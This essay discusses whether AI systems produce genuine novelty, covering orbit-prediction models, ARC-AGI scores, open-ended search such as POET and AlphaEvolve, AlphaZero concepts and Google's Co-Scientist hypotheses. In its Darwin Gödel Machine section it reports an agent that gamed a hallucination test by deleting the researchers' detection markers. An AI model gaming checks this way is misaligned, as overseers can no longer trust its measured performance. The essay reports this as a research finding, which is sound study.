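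*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens did not indicate that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, so the model had to learn the layout of space during training, and it learned it only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used the coordinates themselves and added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to correct small errors. Without the noise, errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.

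What the model learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, its internal numbers encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, this reversed, and the force reached about 0.999. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step Δ*t*:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

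Force determines acceleration, so computing the force would help a model limited to two positions. The model with 100 positions made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favored Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces.

This is a partial success for machine learning, and it relied heavily on people. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law, and they found the force inside the model because they knew what to look for. They acknowledge that their model did not output any law. They also gave every simulated sun the same gravitational strength, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. Finding the force in a model's internal numbers also doesn't show that the model would use it on a new task, which Vafa and colleagues tested.

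### From small models to large ones

Small models are especially useful for studying generalization because researchers know exactly what was in the training data. The one small model in the orbit experiment is enough to show that excellent prediction does not guarantee an understanding of causes. The experiment cannot show that a frontier model would fail in the same way, because frontier models have trained on text about thousands of subjects, including Newton's law itself, and then on problems with checked answers.

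Both teams also tested existing models. Zhao and colleagues further trained two models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on their letter problems and saw similar declines. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of 450 moments, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. The test covered five solar systems and used models from 2025. Newton's law was surely in the training data of all three models, so the result shows that they failed to recognize where the law applied.

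Success is also harder to interpret in large models. A model that solves a letter puzzle may have been trained on thousands like it. Researchers can reduce this doubt by testing models on content that appeared after training, as Uzunoglu and colleagues did with new materials, or on unpublished problems.

### The "Novelty Horizon"

A recent paper turns the interpolation argument into a general limit. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that a language model cannot reliably perform a task if it requires going outside the convex hull of the training data, reasoning about causes that the training text does not encode, or information from after the training data end. Their evidence comes from one model, GPT-5.2, and one electrical circuit. (They date their version of the model to March 2024, before any GPT-5 model existed.)

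Researchers asked a model to write a program that simulates measurements of a short circuit, once with only basic details and once with the full laboratory procedure. They compared the output with real measurements from a circuit containing diodes, components that limit the voltage. They report similar failures when the model produced the numbers directly.

Kimuya and colleagues' main sign of failure is that the simulated data obeyed Ohm's law too well, but this doesn't show that the program ignored measurement noise. In their experiment, the recorded resistance differed from voltage divided by current by about 0.006 ohms, while in the simulated data the difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is a computer's rounding error. But the prompt asked for a "computed" resistance. If a program generates a voltage of 0.50 volts and a current of 0.25 amperes, however noisy, and divides one by the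 other, it gets exactly 2 ohms. Kimuya and colleagues also describe the typical program for the basic prompt as adding separate noise to the voltage and the current.

The other comparisons have problems too. The basic prompt did not mention the diodes, so it gave the model no basis for simulating them. The law that Kimuya and colleagues use as a standard fits their own measurements with a slightly negative R², which is worse than guessing the average voltage. The simulated data fit the law much worse. The clearest real error came with the full procedure, when the model's program kept the voltage below 0.3 volts while the real circuit stayed above that.

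Even if GPT-5.2 had failed a fair test on this circuit, that would not establish the horizon. Kimuya and colleagues did not have the model's training data, so they could not check whether the circuit lay outside the hull of that data. And if leaving the hull made a task impossible, image classifiers would fail on nearly every new photograph, because nearly all of them lie outside the hull of the training images. The study also did not compare the model with engineers, who would have trouble inventing the exact noise of a sensor they had never used. In their conclusion, Kimuya and colleagues say they are not making an absolute claim that language models can never generate novel data, but they also call the human scientist the "sole author of discovery", which a test on one circuit cannot show.

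### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The models in these experiments learned mostly by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning instead rewards any output that passes a check, so it might take a model further beyond its training data. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

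The dispute turns on a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
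| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Training makes this model four times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. But it also concentrates the model on methods that suit the easy problem, so the original model solves more when each model gets 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics and science problems, the share that a model with 32 billion parameters solved, given 128 attempts at each, was about 9 percentage points higher before reinforcement learning than after.

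A model can score well by guessing when *k*, the number of attempts per problem, is large. Answers in one popular mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions, so guessing doesn't explain the whole result.

Researchers at Nvidia replied with *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps, longer than was usual, on a wide mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that the original model could already solve, training brought little or no gain when the models were allowed many attempts,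 consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment similar to Zhao's. A model was taught individual operations on strings, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. It could then solve problems that combined more operations than any it had practiced, but imitation training on the same kind of problem did not produce this ability. Failure to recombine may therefore come from the training method rather than from language models as such.

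In December 2025, Zhang, Neubig and a different Yue described conditions under which both sides could be right. In the controlled experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the original model had room to improve and the practice problems were just beyond what it could reliably do. A model learns little from problems that are too easy, and it earns no reward on problems so hard that every attempt fails.

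Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so even an untrained model would eventually solve any problem with unlimited attempts. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, one can say the model already had the ability and training only made it reliable, but the ability was of no practical use before training.

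### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019, and Felin and Holweg cited them as a test of reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which an unstated rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organizers keep the test puzzles out of public view, so memorized answers don't help. The rules draw on simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so specialist knowledge helps little. Guessing doesn't work either, because even a five-by-five grid with ten colors can be filled in 10²⁵ ways.

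A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the first set of puzzles in December 2024, within the organizers' cost limit. On the second version, the released o3 scored 3 percent. The third version replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*.

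Mowshowitz gives the November 2026 results in the post on GPT-6.2 Astra and in another, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. On the third version, some results come from the standard test setup and one from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models:

| Test | Model and date | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | o3, May 2025 | | 3% |
| Version 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | | 95.8% |
| Version 3 | Leading models, March 2026 | | Under 1% |
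| Version 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| Version 3 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Standard | 79% |
| Version 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Adapted | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, so Astra's 100 percent does not show that it is the stronger player. The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores shows how much a model's score can depend on the software around it.

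These results are evidence that language models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen, because each hidden puzzle has its own rule. But once a version of the puzzles is public, the kind of puzzle becomes familiar, since developers can train on the practice puzzles, as OpenAI did for the o3 preview, and generate many more like them. The drop from 75.7 to 3 percent between puzzle versions suggests that skill at one kind of puzzle did not fully transfer to a harder kind, although the two scores come from different versions of o3.

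A hidden puzzle counts as a new case under the four levels of novelty, and often as a new combination of simple ideas. In the third version, the player must also discover the goal, but that goal already exists because a designer put it into the game.

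## Can a program set its own goals and keep producing new things?

Some researchers want to build open-ended programs, which would find their own problems instead of solving ones set by a designer, and would keep producing new things indefinitely. To know whether a program is open-ended, these researchers need a definition that separates interesting novelty from mere change.

### Surprising, but learnable

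Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, and the observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

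- **Novelty:** for every *T* after *t*, there is a still later artifact *T*′ that is harder to predict, so ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability:** seeing more artifacts always helps, so ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t*′ lies between *t* and *T*.

For example, an engineering student who has seen ten designs might have an error of 2 on the twelfth and 6 on the fortieth. Once she has studied the first 39, her error on the fortieth might fall to 1.

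Random noise on a television fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has learned that every pixel is equally likely to take any shade, no later picture is harder to predict than the last. Tic-tac-toe between two perfect players also fails it, because an observer who knows all their games has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random patterns fails the learnability condition, because earlier patterns do not help the observer predict the next one.

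Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse could not learn from the aircraft designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find none of them new.

The definition also admits some dull systems. Suppose a program repeatedly flips a coin and moves a marker one step left or right. The best prediction of the marker's later position is its current position, and the average squared error equals the number of steps in between. The error therefore grows for positions further ahead and shrinks as the observer sees more of the marker's path, so the marker meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features are worth predicting, so an observer who doesn't care where the marker is can ignore it. But then the observer, not the system, is judging what is worthwhile.

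The economist George Shackle had also used surprise in place of frequency. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949), he proposed that decision makers rate each outcome they imagine by its potential surprise, or how surprised they would be if it happened. The rating runs from zero for something perfectly possible to a maximum for something impossible. Unlike probabilities, these ratings don't have to add up to one. The conservationist who gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two outcomes of releasing a moth would have to lower at least one to make room for a third, but could rate all three at zero potential surprise. Shackle's measure still applies only to outcomes somebody has imagined, whereas the error in Hughes and colleagues' definition also registers an artifact nobody had imagined, once it appears.

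### The Knightian blind spot

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025), Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues argue that the basic mathematics of machine learning leaves out Knightian uncertainty. They use the term to mean unknown unknowns, which is closer to radical novelty than to what Knight meant by it.

Their main example is reinforcement learning, which usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The researcher fixes all of these before training. The agent then learns to maximize the expected value of

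*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

where each *R* is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps later counts for only about 0.00004 as much as an immediate one, so the agent is almost indifferent to distant consequences. Training also usually consists of separate episodes. A robot may learn to finish slightly faster by wearing out its motors, because every episode starts with fresh ones.

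Researchers have developed versions in which the rewards or the environment can vary, but someone must specify how they vary. Lehman and colleagues call this approach anticipate-and-train. They doubt that a self-driving car trained only in the United States could drive in Britain straight away, as human visitors do.

They contrast this with biological evolution, which they describe as diversify-and-filter. Organisms vary in many directions at once, and each species' adaptations create new situations for the others. Lineages that can't cope die out, however long they have lasted. Evolution can also change any part of an organism, including how it learns. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, though their ancestors had never encountered those waters.

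However, the mussels, like the Wright brothers, are an example chosen with the knowledge that they succeeded. Adaptation to unforeseen change through evolution depends partly on the failure of individual lineages. Trilobites, for example, lasted more than 200 million years before they died out. An investor with fifty companies could also accept some failures, but Haloid could not because it had only one copier.

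The main objection to Lehman and colleagues is that large language models, though trained within these formalisms, already handle many situations that their developers did not anticipate. Lehman and colleagues accept this and attribute it to the breadth of the training data, which lets models interpolate in most ordinary situations. They expect models to fail where the data offer little support, and cite the ARC puzzles as an example. The puzzles are now weaker evidence, since the best model solves nearly all of the second version, although developers train models on similar puzzles, which is itself a form of anticipate-and-train. The argument also has a gap, because a training method can produce an ability that its mathematics does not represent. By their own account, evolution produced robust organisms without any mathematics of uncertainty.

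*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with an incomplete list of states and adds each new one when it gets there. The agent knows nothing about a new state, so it first gives that state the average value of the states it already knows. If three known rooms have values of 2, 4 and 9, a newly found room starts at 5. Zhu and colleagues prove that, over many episodes, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. With four times as many episodes, the average loss per episode falls by about half.

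Their result shows that an agent can learn efficiently without a complete list of states. But the proof assumes that an unknown state is very probably worth no more than the average known one. The agent also has a fixed set of actions and receives its rewards from the environment, so it can discover new states but not new actions or goals.

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes a harder test, in which the rules of a game change without warning. In chess, for example, rooks might start moving like bishops halfway through a game. The test is a design for future benchmarks, and the paper reports no scores.

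### Searching without a target

A measure of progress can lead a search away from its goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this deception. In a maze, for example, only a wall may separate a dead end from the exit. If a search rewards robots for getting close to the exit, they will gather in the dead end, because every route out of it first leads away from the exit.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, does not reward closeness to the exit. A population of small neural networks steers simulated robots through a maze, and the program records where each robot stops. It scores each network by the average distance from its robot's stopping point to the nearest stopping points of other robots, past and present. The program then copies the highest-scoring networks with small changes and repeats the process. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced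 a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when the program rewarded closeness to the exit.

This works partly because a maze has few places to stop, so robots that keep reaching new ones eventually reach the exit. In a larger space, most new behavior may be useless. The researchers also chose to compare robots by where they stopped. If they had compared the exact angles of the wheels instead, the search could have collected endless new wobbles. The researchers were also the ones who wanted a robot to reach the exit and recognized when one had.

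The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) goes further by inventing problems as well as solutions. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on two-legged walkers in a simulated obstacle course. The program starts with a walker on easy ground and then repeats four steps:

1. It alters existing courses, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump.
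2. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers those least like earlier ones.
3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a walker if another does better.

The last step lets a skill learned on one course help on another. On three difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, agents trained from scratch in the ordinary way scored below 40, where success required 230.

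Wang and colleagues hoped that such algorithms could keep creating new capabilities without limit. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original POET had trouble balancing creativity with optimization. It could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, so it eventually ran short of new courses. The enhanced version generated terrain more flexibly and kept inventing and solving new courses for longer. But both versions produced only terrain and ways of walking across it, because people had fixed the walker's body, the physics and the reward for moving forward.

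### Evolving programs with a language model

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. A language model can propose changes that make sense, which lets evolutionary search work directly on programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as maintaining a population of programs that each encode a possible solution. A language model writes variations on some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on speeding up calculations with encrypted data, adds that only correct, high-ranking programs return to the population. The system also preserves some variety, for instance by evolving separate groups of programs, so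 that variations on one early success do not fill the population.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. The saving grows when a program splits a larger matrix into blocks and applies the method at several levels. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices requires five levels, so it takes 48⁵ or about 255 million multiplications instead of 49⁵ or about 282 million. Although AlphaEvolve didn't need a person to supply the idea, a person still had to give it the goal of using fewer multiplications.

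Open-source systems can now do this kind of search. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Choosing what to search for takes more human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. They often learned what to ask for only after seeing early results.

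Jenny Zhang and colleagues applied evolutionary search to an AI agent's own code in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The agent consists of a language model and a program that controls how the model reads files, edits them and uses other tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it rewrite part of that program. It then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Weaker versions are kept because a later improvement may build on them. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the real software problems in the SWE-bench test, up from 20 percent at the start.

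The language model itself did not change, and people supplied the programming tasks and the tests. In a separate trial, the researchers scored agents on how rarely they made up the results of using a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results. A program that can rewrite itself may therefore score well on a test without improving at what the test is meant to measure.

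### Does self-play produce new concepts?

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could still be read from its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

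They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a simple pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger along the chosen line. Each pattern was a candidate concept, and it had to pass two tests:

- **Teachability:** an earlier version of AlphaZero studied positions that illustrated the concept. The concept passed if that version then agreed more often with the final AlphaZero on other positions of the same kind.
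- **Novelty:** the concept passed if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Their combined score, counting AlphaZero's move as correct, rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. One player improved from 0 to 5 out of 12, while another went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

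Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A second group of grandmasters who studied ordinary difficult puzzles would have helped rule out these explanations. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the results by concept imply one of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report.

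In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a small pawn move near the black king, and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players know both ideas, but rarely sacrifice a queen for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine known ones in ways that go against human chess principles. These concepts are therefore closer to new combinations than to new concepts like the electron. The study is still good evidence that self-play can produce useful ideas that are rare or missing in human games, although AlphaZero's goal of checkmate came from the rules of chess.

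### Choosing what to investigate

A scientist with a table of data has no rule for deciding which question is worth asking. AutoDiscovery, which searches for hypotheses with a language model, uses surprise as a guide. The model rates a hypothesis from 0 for definitely false to 1 for definitely true. A program then tests the hypothesis on the data, and the model rates it again. If the average rating moves from 0.2 to 0.7, the surprise is 0.5. The search then favors lines of inquiry that have produced large shifts.

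*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) identified a flaw in AutoDiscovery. The system always measured surprise against the model's original beliefs, so it could repeatedly count versions of the same finding as surprising. Human experts judged that earlier findings were already relevant to 13 of 44 hypotheses it had counted as surprising in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

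Agarwal and colleagues therefore showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its first rating. On five datasets, covering subjects such as archaeology, freshwater fish and mortgages, this removed about 37 percent of the surprises. Using the corrected surprise as the reward did not improve the search. The search improved when the researchers skipped hypotheses that earlier findings had already made more or less believable and prioritized those least like earlier ones. The revised search produced about 31 percent more surprises by the corrected measure.

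This fits Hughes and colleagues' definition better than the original method, because the observer now learns from what it has seen. But the experiment measured changes in one model's ratings, not the value of the findings to scientists. Even an accidental correlation in a small dataset can change a rating. The system also chose its hypotheses within datasets people had collected, so it could not decide to measure something else.

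*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems where testing every idea is too expensive. A language model proposes candidates, and a statistical model predicts each one's score, with an uncertainty. Suppose it predicts 0.70 ± 0.05 for candidate A and 0.60 ± 0.20 for candidate B. A common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 0.75 for A and 0.80 for B, so the system tests B. The result updates the statistical model and guides the next proposals.

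Yu and colleagues compared this system with a language model that reflected on its own results. They tested both on three tasks:

| Task | Measure | Result compared with the language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a program that trains a neural network | How well the network predicts text | 2.4 times the improvement |
| Designing part of an antibody | Binding energy (lower is better) | 18.2% lower after 200 tests |
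| Designing molecules for several aims at once | Combined quality of the best trade-offs | 62.4% higher |

Yu and colleagues use "discovery" only for a search that reaches candidates it previously could not express, reach or model. The scores in the table do not isolate discovery in this sense, because a search can also improve by choosing better which familiar kinds of candidates to test. In a footnote, they exclude discoveries for which nobody can yet specify the search space, the evaluation or the objective. Asking what offices might do with cheap copies was a discovery of that kind.

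### Who decides what is worth keeping?

People supplied some measure of worth for every one of these systems, though some measures were much more specific than others:

| System | Goal or measure of worth | Verifier | Space of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Distance from earlier stopping points | Maze simulator | Networks that steer a robot |
| POET | New courses of suitable difficulty, and progress along them | Physics simulator | Obstacle courses and walkers |
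| AlphaEvolve | The user's score | The user's evaluator | Computer programs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Share of programming tasks solved | Software tests | Versions of the agent's code |
| AlphaZero | Winning at chess | Rules of chess | Ways of playing chess |
| AutoDiscovery | Change in a language model's belief | Analysis of a chosen dataset | Hypotheses about that dataset |
| Large Discovery Models | A preset objective | A limited number of tests | Programs, antibodies or molecules |

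None of these systems has kept producing novelty indefinitely without a human-written measure of worth. Even with such a measure, novelty can run out. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the variety of tasks and the size of its network were limited.

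Requiring a program to set its own goals may be too strict, since people didn't write their own basic drives either. Whether a machine could own its goals, as people are said to, is a separate question. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that engineers supply the rewards in AI, while evolution ultimately supplied those of animals. They also argue that evolution has no single score to maximize. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, and neither is the better solution. A program could similarly face only a test of survival instead of a detailed objective, but someone would still have to build a world rich enough for survival to lead to anything interesting.

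A language model could also judge what is interesting. Hughes and colleagues think this could work because such models have learned what humans find interesting from their training text. Nobody would then have to write a scoring rule for each problem. But Lehman and colleagues warn that a model trained to recognize good answers may not recognize a good answer of a completely new kind. They suggest testing this by giving such models correct but highly unusual solutions and measuring how often the models reject them.

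## Are AI-generated scientific hypotheses new, and do they hold up?

Several hypotheses from AI systems have held up in the laboratory, but nearly all of them are new cases or new combinations of known ideas. Even this limited novelty is often hard to confirm, because raters may think a hypothesis is new when it has already been published. Biologists have tested hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist, a system described in *Nature* in May 2026.

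### From a question to a ranked list

In Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), a scientist gives the Co-Scientist system a research goal in ordinary language. A supervisor program breaks the goal into steps and assigns them to several agents, which are programs based on the Gemini language model. Each agent has one job. A generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and a proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search stays varied. A reflection agent criticizes each hypothesis as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates, and an evolution agent combines and revises the winners. The revised hypotheses go through the same process again. A meta-review agent then writes a proposal, and the scientist decides what to test.

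The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, as chess does. A hypothesis rated *d* points above its opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). For example, a hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 76 percent of the time. If a match can change a rating by at most 32 points, a common limit in chess, the higher-rated hypothesis gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing.

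Unlike chess ratings, which are based on the results of games, the system's Elo ratings are based on a language model's judgments. A high rating means that the model judged an idea better than its rivals, not that the idea is true. Google DeepMind reports that the system spends most of its computation checking hypotheses against papers and databases. Those checks can expose a hypothesis that conflicts with known facts, but confirming one about something nobody has measured requires laboratory work.

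### Drugs for scarred livers

Liver fibrosis is a buildup of scar tissue made largely of collagen. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the genes. It suggested blocking three targets: HDAC enzymes, the enzyme DNMT1 and the protein BRD4. For comparison, one of the researchers read the literature and chose two other targets. Drugs against one, EZH2, had already reduced fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment.

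The team tested the drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells, in which the collagen-producing cells glow. They added a fibrosis-causing protein and one of the drugs, then measured the glow over the following days. The HDAC drug and all three BRD4 drugs blocked fibrosis at doses that did not harm the cells. The drugs against the researcher's two targets did not work, and neither did the DNMT1 drug, which was also toxic. The HDAC drug, vorinostat, which is already approved as a cancer treatment, also reduced the protein's changes to DNA packaging by 91 percent.

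Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of the researcher's two did. Five targets are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better. If two of the five were going to work no matter who chose them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. The organoids also received each drug at the same time as the protein that causes fibrosis, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, whereas most patients would need a drug that reverses it.

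The BRD4 idea held up, but it wasn't new. *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis* (Ding and colleagues, 2015) had already reported that JQ1, one of the same three drugs, reduced fibrosis in mice. Testing the idea in human organoids was useful, but by the four levels of novelty it was a new case of a known kind.

Co-Scientist's ideas for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, went a little further. It suggested KIRA6, a compound that was not an established candidate for this cancer. Google's researchers reported in 2025 that KIRA6 halved the survival of leukemia cells in a dish at concentrations from 13 to 817 nanomolar, depending on the cell line. The idea is a new combination of a known compound and a known disease. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the researchers want rigorous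 preclinical and clinical tests.

### The case of the borrowed tails

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerns phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular species of bacteria and injects the DNA. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that live inside bacteria and exploit phages to spread. A cf-PICI has genes for building a head but none for a tail, so it should not be able to enter a new cell on its own. Yet researchers have found cf-PICIs in more than 200 species of bacteria, according to O'Hare, in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*.

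Penadés says in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* that his team wrongly assumed for years that whatever came out of an infected cell was a complete particle, ready to infect another. The cell bursts and releases heads without tails, which then attach to loose tails outside the cell. The tails can come from different phages, so the same head can enter different species depending on which tail it picks up.

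Costa's laboratory first asked Co-Scientist how bacteria begin conjugation, another way of passing on DNA. It produced five hypotheses, but the team realized that testing even the best one would take many months. Penadés suggested asking about the cf-PICIs instead, because the team already knew the answer and had not published it. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that a pending patent had delayed publication. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's result: cf-PICIs take tails from diverse phages. Co-Scientist reached this answer in days, while the laboratory had taken years.

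The material Co-Scientist received included the team's own 2023 paper, which already said that cf-PICIs steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. Penadés later said that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together. The podcast's host, however, introduced the hypothesis as one that the AI had put forward "entirely on its own". Horizons concluded that Co-Scientist could have known nothing of the result, which is true of the unpublished experiments but not of the 2023 finding.

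So the part missing from the literature was fairly small, but it was the part that had held up the experts. Co-Scientist's output contained the final answer and suggested studying two proteins, the adapter and the connector, which the team knew determined which tails fit. According to Penadés, the output did not explain how the process happens and lacked many of the new concepts in the team's paper.

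This was a new combination. It could have been slightly more than that if Co-Scientist had considered and rejected the belief that the tails must come from the same cell. But it may have reached its answer by overlooking that belief, which the experts needed an experiment to abandon. The match between its answer and theirs doesn't show which happened.

Confirmation against an unpublished result shows that the hypothesis was right and that the system did not copy it from a published answer, but not how far it was from what was already in print. One success also doesn't give a success rate, especially when the scientists had picked the question after years of deciding that it was worth asking. Another suggestion from Co-Scientist was that cf-PICIs might also spread by conjugation. This is a harder test because the team did not know the answer and has only begun to investigate it.

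### What happened when experts rated the ideas, then carried them out

Laboratory tests are slow, so many studies ask experts to rate ideas instead. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one research idea each. A system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. They compared three groups of 49 ideas: human ideas, AI ideas that the system ranked highest, and AI ideas that a person picked. A language model rewrote all the ideas in a similar style to hide who had written them. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

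| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers in a study by Si and colleagues rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones. However, most of the human participants came up with their idea just for the study, and on average they did not consider it one of their best. The reviewers also often disagreed with one another. When the researchers used half of the reviewers to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with that sorting only about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The AI system also repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on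 each topic were distinct.
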